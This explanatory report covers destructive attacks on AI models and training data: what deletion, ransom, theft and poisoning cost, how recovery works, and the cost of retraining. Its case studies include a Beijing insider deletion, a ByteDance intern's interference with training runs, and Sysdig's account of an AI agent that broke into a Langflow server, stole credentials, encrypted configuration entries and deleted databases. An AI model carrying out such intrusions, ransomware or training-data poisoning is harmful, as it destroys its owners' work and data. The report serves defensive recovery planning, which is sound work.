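# Destructive attacks on AI models and training data: what rebuilding costs and how to plan recovery

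## What is lost when a model and its training data are wiped?

A destructive attack on an AI system deletes or scrambles the files the system runs on, or the files its owner would need to rebuild it. Intruders, malfunctioning software, and insiders with valid passwords can all do this. How much the owner loses depends on which files were destroyed and whether copies exist elsewhere. The owner can download a public model again, and can repeat a calculation if the inputs survive. But if a doctor's corrections to 5,000 draft letters are lost and no copy exists, a doctor has to redo them.

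When people talk about losing a model, they usually mean losing the file that holds its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A large language model has billions of them. A training program sets them by running the model on many examples and changing the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to what the examples call for.

### From base model to deployed weights

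Most organizations build their language model from a base model, which is a general model that somebody has already trained on an enormous amount of text. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters. Each step of building it leaves behind files, and any file that training uses or produces is usually called an artifact. Staff pick a base model, collect old letters, remove the names, and ask doctors to correct or rank sample drafts. Engineers write the training code and choose its settings, such as how large each change to the weights may be and how many times the run goes through the data. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume after a crash. The engineers evaluate several checkpoints on letters kept out of training, choose one, and copy its weights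 to the servers that the doctors use.

The Allen Institute for AI released an unusually complete set of artifacts for the language models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025): the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the datasets for each stage, the code, the training logs and the test suite. The researchers trained the base model in three stages, the first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other two on 100 billion or fewer each. For the reasoning version, "Think", they then trained on worked answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally by reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that score well. They ran each of these later stages several times with different settings, so a record of which settings worked is also worth keeping.

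Knowing which weights each model was trained from matters as much as having a list of what was lost. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies the 7-billion-weight Olmo models, the version for ordinary chat ("Instruct") started from the weights that Think had after its first fine-tuning stage, not from the base model. It was then trained on about 2.2 million further examples and 260,000 answer pairs. Somebody who lost that intermediate file and wanted to repeat Instruct's training would first have to repeat Think's first fine-tuning stage.

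### Which files can come back

The table groups the usual artifacts by how an owner without a backup could recover them.

| Artifact | Way back | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Download | The publisher still offers exactly that version |
| Privately trained base model | Recompute | All its training data, code and settings, and a very large run |
| Public source documents | Download | The pages are still online and unchanged |
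| Private documents | People | Someone else holds a copy, or staff collect or write them again |
| Cleaned and filtered dataset | Recompute | The source documents and the cleaning code |
| Human labels, corrections, rankings | People | Experts with the same knowledge, and their hours |
| Answers that another model wrote for training | Recompute | That other model is still available |
| The team's own training code and settings | People | Programmers who remember what they did |
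| Checkpoints, fine-tuned weights, adapters | Recompute | The base model, dataset, code and settings |
| Vector index | Recompute | The documents and the embedding model |
| Evaluation tests | Download or people | Public tests are online; staff must rewrite private ones |
| Logs and provenance records | None | A new run produces only its own logs |

A provenance record lists a file's source and the data, code and settings used to produce it. Without one, a team may have every input on disk and still not know which combination produced the model its customers liked.

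Recomputing lost data or a lost model is possible only if the inputs are still available. A filtered dataset can be rebuilt from the raw documents, but it becomes irreplaceable if the same attacker deletes those too. Some inputs are also outside the owner's control. The Instruct examples, for instance, draw partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI decides how long those models stay available. Even with every input, a second training run produces a similar model with different weights.

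Planning a recovery requires knowing how the assets depend on each other, as well as having a list of files. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers, operators and those who control the data to keep an inventory of their assets that includes these dependencies.

### How large the files are

A trained model's weights normally take 2 bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

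A checkpoint that can resume training is much bigger. Adam, the most common family of training algorithms, keeps two running averages for every weight: one of the recent corrections to that weight and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state. Adam also needs a full-precision copy of each weight, because many corrections are too small to register in a 2-byte number. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 12 bytes per weight for the copy and the two averages together, on top of the 2 bytes for the weight itself:

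$$2 + 4 + (4 + 4) = 14 \text{ bytes per weight}, \qquad 70 \text{ billion} \times 14 = 980 \text{ GB}.$$

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 2-byte model. For a model with 70 billion weights, seven times is 980 billion bytes. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, lists 912 GB for a checkpoint of that model size. The difference is almost certainly due to units, since 980 billion bytes is about 912 GB if a gigabyte is counted as 2<sup>30</sup> bytes. MLCommons lists 105 GB for an 8-billion-weight checkpoint, of which 90 GB is optimizer state, evidently including the full-precision copy of the weights.

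*DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports that saved weights alone are not enough to restart a training run. *LLMTailor* finds that without the optimizer's averages, training resumes with large spikes or noisy updates. Once the run is over, the servers need only the 140 GB weights file, so losing the optimizer state matters little unless the team meant to continue training the model.

Many fine-tunes are far smaller than either figure, because the team trained an adapter instead of changing the whole model. The standard method is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it, as the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

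$$W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so together they hold 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. The saving is similar over a whole model. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) put a rank-16 adapter on a model with 1.7 billion weights and got a 35 MB file of 17.4 million numbers. A resumable checkpoint of such an adapter, at the same 14 bytes per number, would be about 244 MB.

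### What an adapter needs

The small file saved for an adapted model is useless without the base model. Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for an adapted version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB, but they note that running it still requires the 350 GB base. By their count, a hundred adapted versions take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Because all hundred share the same base, deleting that one file stops them all.

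An owner who loses a public base model can download it again, but may get a different version. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes a common format in which an adapter consists of a weights file and a settings file. The settings file can give the base model's name and revision (its exact version), but the revision is empty in the printed examples, and the minimum that Hugging Face asks for doesn't include even the name. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the software reads the name from the settings file, loads that base model and adds the adapter to it. If the publisher has since changed the weights under that name, an adapter restored from backup may be loaded onto a base that it wasn't trained with.

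Chen and colleagues measured what happens to adapters when their base model changes. They were studying phone upgrades, not attacks, but an owner who has lost the exact base model is in the same position. Their adapters had learned how each of 19 people tags films. When the base moved to the next generation, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the adapters could not load because the new model has 24 layers instead of 28, and most of them have a different internal structure. When the base was a retrained version with the same architecture, the adapters loaded as before, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, 18 of the 19 users got worse results, and 23% of previously correct answers changed. The second case is arguably worse for recovery, because the system starts up and appears to work.

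In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same direction of effect in a test on one model and one benchmark. They trained an adapter on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. The old adapter did worse on each of the four altered bases than on its original base, but still better than no adapter. Using an adapter with a similar but not identical base therefore gives a degraded system, which may do as a stopgap. The proper remedy is to train a new adapter, but *Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that this is often infeasible because the original fine-tuning data are no longer available.

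An owner can avoid the dependency by merging the adapter into the base model and saving the result as one ordinary model. The merged file is as large as the base, and Hugging Face warns that its software cannot separate the two again.

### What a vector index needs

Many deployed systems look up documents before they answer. They search a vector index, which stores each document as a list of numbers computed by an embedding model. The same model must also convert each incoming question into numbers, so that the software can find the documents whose numbers are closest.

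If only the index is lost, the owner can rebuild it by running the embedding model over the documents again. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of AI chip time, according to *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If the documents are lost, the owner can no longer rebuild the index, and the numbers in a surviving index can't replace the text of a document such as a contract.

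In an unusual case, an attack destroys an embedding model but leaves its index intact. A replacement model encodes documents as different numbers, which do not line up with the stored ones. Zhao and colleagues tested learned translations from the new model's numbers to the old model's. On a typical pair of models, one translation found 46.8% as many relevant documents as the new model would with a fresh index, and the best of five kinds found 64%. The old model with its own index found 94.7%. A translation beat the old model only when both models were from the same family, and then by a negligible margin. An owner who has lost the embedding model should therefore expect to encode every document again.

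### Deletion, ransom, theft and tampering

After a deletion, the owner has whatever copies the attacker could not reach. If the attacker encrypts the files for ransom instead, the owner still has them all but cannot read them without the attacker's key. Ordinary ransomware victims usually get data back. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 98% of American organizations with encrypted data did; 60% used backups and 56% paid and recovered data, so some did both. The worldwide figures in SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* are 66% for backups and 48% for paying.

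These percentages count organizations, not files, and they are a poor reason to rely on paying a ransom. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) examined a ransomware program that mistakenly destroys every file larger than 131,072 bytes. As Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* explains, the program splits a large file into four chunks and encrypts each with its own random number. Decryption needs these numbers as well as the key, but the program writes all four to the same place in memory, so only the last survives and even the attackers cannot undo the damage. The rank-16 adapter for a single matrix is 262,144 bytes, twice the limit, so the program would destroy it as well as the model's much larger weight files.

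After a theft, the owner still has a working model and its training data but no longer has exclusive access to them, and a backup cannot restore that. Attackers often combine theft with destruction. In the Sophos survey, they also stole data in 28% of the US attacks that encrypted it.

Covert tampering leaves a full set of files that the owner can no longer trust. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker adds malicious examples to a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. Because no files are missing, nobody restores from backup, and the backup software keeps copying the altered files. By the time someone notices, the newest clean copy may be months old.

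### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment when the last usable copy was made. Any work that people or machines have done since then is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get a working system back. If the hospital copies its adapter and its doctors' corrections every Sunday at 6 p.m., and a faulty script deletes the originals at noon on Thursday, the recovery point is Sunday evening and nearly four days of corrections are lost. If the engineers restore the system by 6 p.m. on Friday, the recovery time is 30 hours.

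Planners set two recovery targets in advance. *RPO*, from the American standards agency NIST, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organization must recover its data after an outage. NIST's *RTO* defines the recovery time objective as how long a system can stay in recovery before the organization's work suffers. The ETSI standard requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, but it only recommends that they make sure they can restore a known good state.

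## Which attacks on models and training data are on record?

Few cases of people deliberately destroying AI models or training data are on public record, and some are less well supported than the headlines suggest. In the best-documented case, a Beijing court convicted an engineer who deleted another department's models in 2024. It is the only case here with a court's findings and an audited loss. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported ransomware that searches for model files, but it has not shown that the program encrypted anyone's model. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting its training runs.

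### The Beijing deletion

The fullest account is *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which the news site 华龙网 reprinted from the *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, so it mostly gives the prosecution's side. The article identifies the engineer only by the surname Wang and does not name the company.

Wang joined the company in January 2024 as an algorithm engineer in a department that made short dramas with AI. The department kept its files on a group of servers that the newspaper calls cluster A. That summer the company reorganized and built a new cluster, B. Between 23 July and 5 August the department told its staff three times to move their files to B, and said the department would have no right to use A afterwards. All the staff, including Wang, confirmed that they had received the notices, but his old login to A still worked.

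He used it at about 4 p.m. on 3 September. He looked for his own department's folder, didn't find it, and opened the folder of the department that developed AI games. He tried to list its contents and gave up when the system was slow to respond. Then he used full administrator rights to run a command that deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation, and went home.

The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. The folder held all the game department's development files, including training data and several in-house models for generating 3D objects from text and rendering images. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes about 89 TB as "affected", which is safer than saying Wang deleted it, as the headlines do, because staff later recovered most of the data. The command went through about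 5 TB an hour on average, so an alarm in the first hour might have saved most of the folder.

The company dismissed Wang the next day. The game department stopped all development, put its whole staff on recovery, and restored the great majority of the files in nearly 20 days. The published account omits their method. They may have found copies on other machines, retrieved deleted files from the disks (deletion often leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them), or recomputed some files.

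The company probably did not have a complete backup. At 1 GB per second, which an ordinary data-centre network can manage, copying 89 TB takes about 25 hours, not 20 days. The company's auditors also counted computing used in the recovery, and prosecutors later advised the company to improve its backups. The newspaper doesn't describe the files that staff failed to recover, so we can't tell whether they were scratch data or a valuable model.

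### How prosecutors proved intent

Wang told investigators that he had made a mistake. He said he thought cluster A was abandoned because staff had been told in the notices to leave it, and that he didn't know other departments still had data there.

The prosecutors found from messages on Wang's phone that he had agreed to train models for an outside engineer, Gao, using the company's data and processors. In one message Wang mentioned a colleague whom the company had dismissed for running his own job on its machines. In another he offered to run Gao's work on the same machines. The two were still discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. A month later Wang wrote that his next job might not come with such large training resources, and that he would dare to do it again.

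The prosecutors concluded from these messages and other evidence that Wang had deleted the files to make room for models he wanted to download for his private work. They argued that his claim of an honest mistake was not credible because he knew he could lose his job for such work.

The messages establish a motive and show that he knew the side work was forbidden. They are weaker evidence that he knew the game department still needed its files, because someone can want disk space and also believe that a folder is abandoned. His actions on the server seem more telling, because he failed to find his own department's folder and then deleted another department's without having seen what was in it. The trial court accepted the prosecution's case in full.

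### Whether a model is a computer system

The prosecutors charged Wang with sabotaging a computer information system. Chinese regulations define such a system as a human-machine system, built from computers and connected equipment, that collects, processes, stores, transmits and retrieves information according to set purposes and rules. China's supreme court and top prosecutors' office require only that the system can process data automatically. A folder of files does not obviously meet either definition.

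The prosecutors answered that a model combines hardware, software and data. The game department's models ran on cluster A, where they took in and cleaned data, trained on it and saved the resulting weights. Staff worked with them through a development platform. The models also learned from data and gained abilities nobody had programmed. The prosecutors therefore argued that the model itself was the computer system Wang had sabotaged.

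An outside expert brought in by the Beijing prosecutors argued more narrowly that the company's training system was complete and could process data automatically over long periods, although the models were not yet on the market. The expert said that deleting the training data stopped that system from working properly. In June 2025 the prosecutors also held a meeting of specialists in criminal law, computer science and AI, who agreed that both models and training systems met the definition.

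The expert's version looks sounder, because a weights file on a disk processes nothing until a program loads it. Wang's command halted a system in full use. The same reasoning less clearly applies to someone who deletes an archived model that nobody is running, although the owner could lose more that way.

### What the 204,000 yuan paid for

The economic loss in this offence includes the direct loss to the system's users and the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. The prosecutors argued that it should also include the cost of computing. The cluster's graphics processors had been running at full load before the deletion, and their use fell to zero afterwards. The company then had to use staff time and processor time to recover the data and restart training. The prosecutors counted both expenses because they considered them unavoidable.

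A company that owns its processors gets no bill for the hours they run during a recovery, so a court that counted only invoices would miss much of the cost.

The accounting firm that audited the incident found more than 160,000 yuan in wage costs and more than 40,000 yuan in computing costs. In March 2026 the court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay just over 204,000 yuan (about $29,000 at seven yuan to the dollar). He appealed, but a higher court upheld the whole judgment on 26 June. 法治日报's *程序员用代码删公司89TB数据获刑AI算法工程师为干私活删公司89TB数据* (2026) reports the same charge, sentence and award.

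The award of 204,000 yuan covers the cost of a recovery that mostly succeeded. It doesn't measure the value of the models, because it leaves out what the company had spent on developing them and what it might have earned from them. If staff had recovered nothing, they would have had to collect the data and train the models again, and the award gives little indication of what that would have cost. Dividing it by 89 TB to estimate the price of lost AI data therefore produces a meaningless number.

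In December 2025, while the case was still before the court, the prosecutors advised the company to tighten its internal controls, strengthen its backups, set up an emergency response procedure, and train staff in professional ethics and the law. The first three recommendations closely match what had gone wrong. A login still worked after the right to use it had ended, the files took weeks to restore, and a deletion ran overnight before anyone stopped it. According to 华龙网, the company made thorough changes in response.

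### The first JADEPUFFER campaign

Wang was an insider with a password, while the attacker in Sysdig's two reports got in over the internet through a flaw that the software's developers had already fixed.

Michael Clark, director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, named the attacker JADEPUFFER. In his account, the attack was carried out by an AI agent, a language model that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described the first campaign on 1 July. The agent broke into a server running Langflow, a popular tool for building applications on language models, and collected passwords and access keys. It then used that server to attack a second one, which ran a company's production database.

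On the database server, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, which other software needs to run, and deleted the originals. It also deleted entire databases. It did not encrypt any models. The agent found a storage area for machine-learning files near its point of entry, but it targeted files there that looked likely to contain passwords.

The agent left a ransom demand, but payment could not have brought the entries back, because the agent's code generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved or sent it. According to a comment in the code, the deleted databases had already been copied to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that. The Bitcoin address in the demand is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the language model may have reproduced it from its training data, although the address also belongs to a wallet that somebody uses.

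Clark regards the campaign as the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. His best evidence is how quickly the agent fixed its own errors. After one failed login, it worked out the cause and sent a correct multi-step fix within 31 seconds. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks such coverage overlooks the person behind the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes him as saying that an apparently unskilled human directed the agent and let it encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key.

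The two views are compatible, since a person can choose the aim and leave every step to the agent. It makes little difference to the victim, because data encrypted with a forgotten key is effectively deleted, whoever forgot it.

### ENCFORGE

Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the attacker returned to the same Langflow server later in July with a finished ransomware program, ENCFORGE, instead of scripts improvised on the spot. He linked the two campaigns mainly because their ransom notes gave the same contact address.

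ENCFORGE selects files to encrypt by type, using a built-in list of about 180 types. The list covers the common formats for weights and checkpoints, a widely used format for vector indexes, and the usual formats for large training datasets. The attacker can add more types, and the program's help text gives LoRA adapters as an example. Many adapters would already be covered, because the software most people use saves them in SafeTensors, a weights format on the list.

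Clark argues that the program was designed for AI systems from the start, but his own breakdown gives some reason for doubt. He names 22 AI and data formats, about an eighth of the list, and the rest includes Apple's word-processor files and password stores. The program could therefore be a general file encryptor whose author took unusual care over AI formats. The help text is better evidence of intent, because a criminal after office documents would probably not think of adapters as the typical thing to add.

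ENCFORGE closes any programs that are holding the target files open, encrypts parts of each file, renames the file, leaves a ransom note and then deletes itself. Encrypting only parts saves time, which matters with 140 GB weights files. Wang's command was still running the next morning, when staff could stop it. A program that skips most of each file is more likely to finish before anyone looks.

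Clark doesn't report how much of each file the program leaves untouched, or where. The owner of a damaged dataset might be able to salvage the records in the intact parts. A partly scrambled weights file is less useful, because each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before. An owner who had fine-tuned a public model could in principle replace the scrambled weights with the base model's, but the resulting hybrid would be untested.

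ENCFORGE does not steal data. Clark's team found no code in it for sending data over a network, no sign of theft during the session, and no website for publishing stolen files. Many ransomware groups steal data as well as encrypting it, so that even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay. A victim of ENCFORGE alone has no such reason if they have a clean copy out of the attacker's reach.

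### Whether an encrypted model can come back

Clark's claim that encrypted model files "cannot be restored after they are wiped" is wrong if taken literally, for reasons given in his own report. He contrasts these files with ordinary business files, which a company can restore from backup.

ENCFORGE encrypts files rather than wiping them. It generates a key for each run, encrypts the files' contents with it, and then encrypts that key with a public key that the attacker built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can recover the run's key and decrypt the files. In the ransom note, the attacker offers to recover the files and threatens to delete the victim's key if no message arrives within seven days.

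A victim would be unwise to count on that offer. The attacker may not answer, or may never have kept the private key. The program might also contain a mistake like the one in the VECT ransomware, which leaves large files unrecoverable even with a key. ENCFORGE's design allows recovery, unlike that of the first campaign, but the accounts from July don't include a successful decryption.

| | First campaign | ENCFORGE |
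|---|---|---|
| Target | Configuration entries and databases | Files of about 180 types, including models and datasets |
| Encryption key | Displayed once, never saved | Locked with the attacker's public key |
| Could payment work? | No | In principle |
| Evidence of damage | Captured commands against a database server | An attempt to encrypt; no published count of files |

Models can also be restored from backups, since an exact copy of a weights file works exactly as the original did. Clark recommends offline or immutable snapshots of production models, which would be pointless if models could not be restored. He can fairly claim only that the recovery point may be old, with weeks or months of training, fine-tuning and data preparation between it and the attack. Mascellino (2026) makes the same point about this gap in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*.

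Like a customer database, a model keeps changing after its last backup, which is a reason to copy it more often. Companies have backed up their databases for decades, but many may never have added the model folder to the schedule. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a model without a backup costs $75,000 to $500,000.

Where the copies are kept also matters. ENCFORGE contains code that deletes the snapshots Windows keeps on the same machine and turns off Windows' recovery functions. That code was useless on the Linux server in this attack, but it shows that the program's author expected victims to have local copies.

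### Whether ENCFORGE encrypted anybody's models

Sysdig's evidence comes from a single session on a single server. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the researchers had not named the organization, given a number of victims or shown any other use of ENCFORGE. The agent's last script counted the files it had encrypted, but Sysdig did not publish the count. The Hacker News concluded that the evidence shows an attempt at encryption, but not how many model or dataset files the program encrypted. It asked Sysdig for more detail and had received no reply before publication.

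The number may well be zero. The agent first tried to download ENCFORGE to the Langflow server, but the download failed. The researchers later found the program on the attacker's machine under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested, which would explain the failure. The agent then spent five and a half minutes writing a series of scripts to get the program onto the underlying host machine. But the final script copied it from the location where the failed download should have saved it, and Clark does not explain how it could have been there. Unless a later download succeeded and he left it out, the agent tried to launch a program that was missing.

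There is also reason to think that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a machine that security researchers leave open to attack so that they can watch what attackers do. Sysdig doesn't say that it was one. But in the first report, Clark describes the agent repeatedly reading and acting on "planted" text that it found on its target, in sessions weeks apart, and ordinary companies don't plant text for intruders to read. He also mentions that the agent saved a stolen password file "inside the jail", a closed-off area where a program can run without reaching the real machine, and that the system logged the file as a captured artifact.

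The attacker's return also suggests that researchers ran the server and left it vulnerable to see what the attacker would do next. Sysdig had just published a report on the first break-in, but the flaw that let the attacker in was still open on the same server. A company that had lost data through that flaw would presumably have fixed it.

The evidence isn't conclusive, but ENCFORGE's only known use was most likely against a decoy, and probably no company lost a model. Sysdig could easily settle the question. By contrast, Clark describes the database server in the first campaign as a separate production system and the attacker's real target. But The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* found no confirmation even of that attack from a victim, the police or another security company, and noted that Sysdig sells products to detect such attacks.

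Later summaries claim more than this evidence supports. Clark wrote, as a general warning, that one run of ENCFORGE encrypts every model on shared storage. Mascellino's article presents this as something the program had been observed to do. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the harm as "realized, not hypothetical". The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated and not its official view, but anyone counting incidents from that database would still count this one as a company that lost its models.

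ENCFORGE shows that at least one attacker thinks model files are worth holding to ransom and has a working, or nearly working, program for doing so. That is enough to justify keeping a copy where attackers cannot reach it, but it is no basis for estimating how many companies have suffered such an attack.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts spread on Chinese social media claiming that an intern at ByteDance had sabotaged the training of the company's large language model, affecting more than 8,000 graphics processors and costing over $10 million.

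ByteDance confirmed part of this in a public statement on 19 October. It said that an intern in its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with training jobs in one of the team's research projects, and that it had dismissed him in August. It called the figures in the posts seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

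The following month ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court, asking for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. The company alleged that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack his team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources.

These are one party's allegations, and ByteDance had reasons both to understate and to overstate the harm. In October it was reassuring customers and the public, and in November it was asking for damages. The 8 million yuan it asked for is about 39 times the Beijing award, but the two figures are not comparable, because auditors calculated the Beijing figure from wages and processor time and a court accepted it.

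If the allegations are true, the loss also differed in kind from the one in Wang's case. ByteDance accused the intern of disrupting training jobs, not of deleting a finished model or a dataset. Such disruption wastes processor time and, probably worse, the time of researchers who look for a fault in their own work. If a run crashes, the team can resume from the last checkpoint. But if it keeps going and produces bad results, every checkpoint since the interference began is suspect, as after covert tampering, and a month of undetected interference could waste a month of work.

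### How common such attacks are

Nobody can calculate a rate of loss from these cases because the published reports don't include how many organizations keep models or how many have lost some to an attack. Ransomware surveys such as Sophos's cover many organizations, but the usual figures give the share of victims that had data encrypted, without separating model weights from other data.

This leaves a large gap in the record, because ransomware can destroy a model without specifically targeting AI file formats. VECT, for example, would destroy nearly every weights file it reached. Companies that lost a server to ordinary ransomware in recent years have probably lost fine-tuned models too, and reported the incident, if at all, as a ransomware attack. Model losses may therefore be fairly common even if attacks aimed at models are rare.

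How these three cases became public suggests that other attacks have not. The Beijing company went to the police seven weeks after the deletion, and the prosecutors' newspaper reported the case almost two years after the deletion, without naming the company. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and issued its statement in October, when rumours were already circulating. ENCFORGE was discovered because a security company was monitoring the server.

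A victim has several reasons to keep quiet. An insider case is embarrassing, especially when the insider used a login that the company should have cancelled. Customers and investors may ask why a valuable model had no backup. Laws on reporting data breaches mostly concern personal information, so a company that loses only weights may not have to tell anyone. If staff recover the files within weeks, as they did in Beijing, outsiders may never notice the attack.

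Ransomware attacks that steal no data are even harder to count. Gangs that steal data usually publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, and researchers rely heavily on those lists. An attacker who only encrypts files has no stolen data to publish, so the victims don't appear on such lists. A company hit by ENCFORGE could restore its models, pay the ransom, or write the models off, and in each case the attacker and the company might be the only ones who knew.

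Other pressures encourage exaggeration. Security companies gain customers from alarming discoveries, and incident databases can repeat alarming accounts without the details that qualify them. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, for instance, leaves out that the Beijing staff recovered most of the files.

Clark expects attacks to become more frequent because an AI agent lets people with little skill run a whole ransomware operation cheaply. That is plausible, and organizations are starting to prepare. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October on RAID-AI, a framework for assessing how ready an organization is for ransomware attacks on its AI systems. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its models cannot yet look up the odds of an attack, but it can find out much more about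 what losing a model would cost.

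## What does it cost to train a lost fine-tuned model again?

The chips for one ordinary fine-tuning run cost between a few dollars and about a thousand. Replacing a lost model can still cost hundreds of thousands, mostly because a team rarely gets a good model from its first run, and because people have to plan the runs and check the results. The whole bill is

$$\text{runs} \times \text{chip-hours per run} \times \text{price per chip-hour} + \text{staff} + \text{data work} + \text{evaluation}.$$

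A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Data work means preparing a surviving dataset for retraining. If the dataset is also lost, recreating it can cost more than everything else in the formula.

### How many chip-hours a run takes

Engineers usually estimate the computing in a training run by counting 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the model. It calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs, at 2 operations per weight, and how it depends on the weights themselves, at 2 more. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens,

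$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{6 \times N \times D}{\text{useful operations per second} \times 3{,}600}.$$

If the run goes through the data three times, $D$ is three times the size of the dataset.

Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or about 33 chip-hours. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same data takes about 290 chip-hours. If the larger model trains on 100 billion tokens, as it might to learn a new language or a technical field, it takes about 29,000 chip-hours.

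A billion tokens is a lot for a fine-tune. If each of the hospital's 5,000 corrected letters, together with the notes it summarizes, is 2,000 tokens long, three passes over the data total 30 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-weight model on them takes one chip-hour.

A speed of 400 trillion operations per second is slightly optimistic for the H100, the Nvidia chip that many teams still use for fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, which is 376 trillion operations per second by the rule of 6. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports 1,700 chip-hours for training a 4-billion-weight model on 80 billion tokens. That works out to about 314 trillion operations per second per chip, using ordinary code on a related Nvidia chip.

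Training runs also stop and restart. At 1,960 tokens per second, the 5.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The time Ettinger and colleagues report, including crashes and other engineering problems, comes to about 977,000 chip-hours, a quarter more. A budget based on the 400 trillion figure therefore needs at least a third more chip-hours.

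Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only that part. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, so counting them all would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18. The count is also lower for an adapter run, which needs roughly 4 operations per weight instead of 6 because it doesn't have to calculate how the error depends on the base model's weights. The bigger saving is in memory. A full fine-tune of a model with 70 billion weights needs at least the 980 GB that a resumable checkpoint takes up, or thirteen 80 GB chips, while an adapter run needs little more than 140 GB for the weights, plus some working space.

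### What a chip-hour costs

The price of renting an H100 chip depends on the seller and the month. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that customers of specialist cloud companies were paying $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged much more, about $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour without a long contract, according to prices the consultancy IntuitionLabs collected in September.

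| Training run | Chip-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 1 billion tokens | 33 | $91 | $118 | $229 |
| 70 billion weights, 1 billion tokens | 292 | $800 | $1,030 | $2,010 |
| 70 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 29,167 | $80,000 | $103,000 | $201,000 |

Published adapter runs are as cheap as the formula's estimates. The longest runs in *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), on a model with 30 billion weights, took up to three hours on eight chips. At the October price, those 24 chip-hours would cost about $66. The paper's experiments took around 200 chip-hours in total.

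These sums include only the time the chips are working, but someone who rents a server also pays for the time it sits idle. Renting an eight-chip server for 30 days comes to 5,760 chip-hours, or nearly $16,000, even if the runs themselves take a tenth of those hours.

### Reinforcement learning and long training

Reinforcement learning costs more than training on fixed examples because the model must first generate the answers it learns from. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so a single step could require generating almost 17 million tokens.

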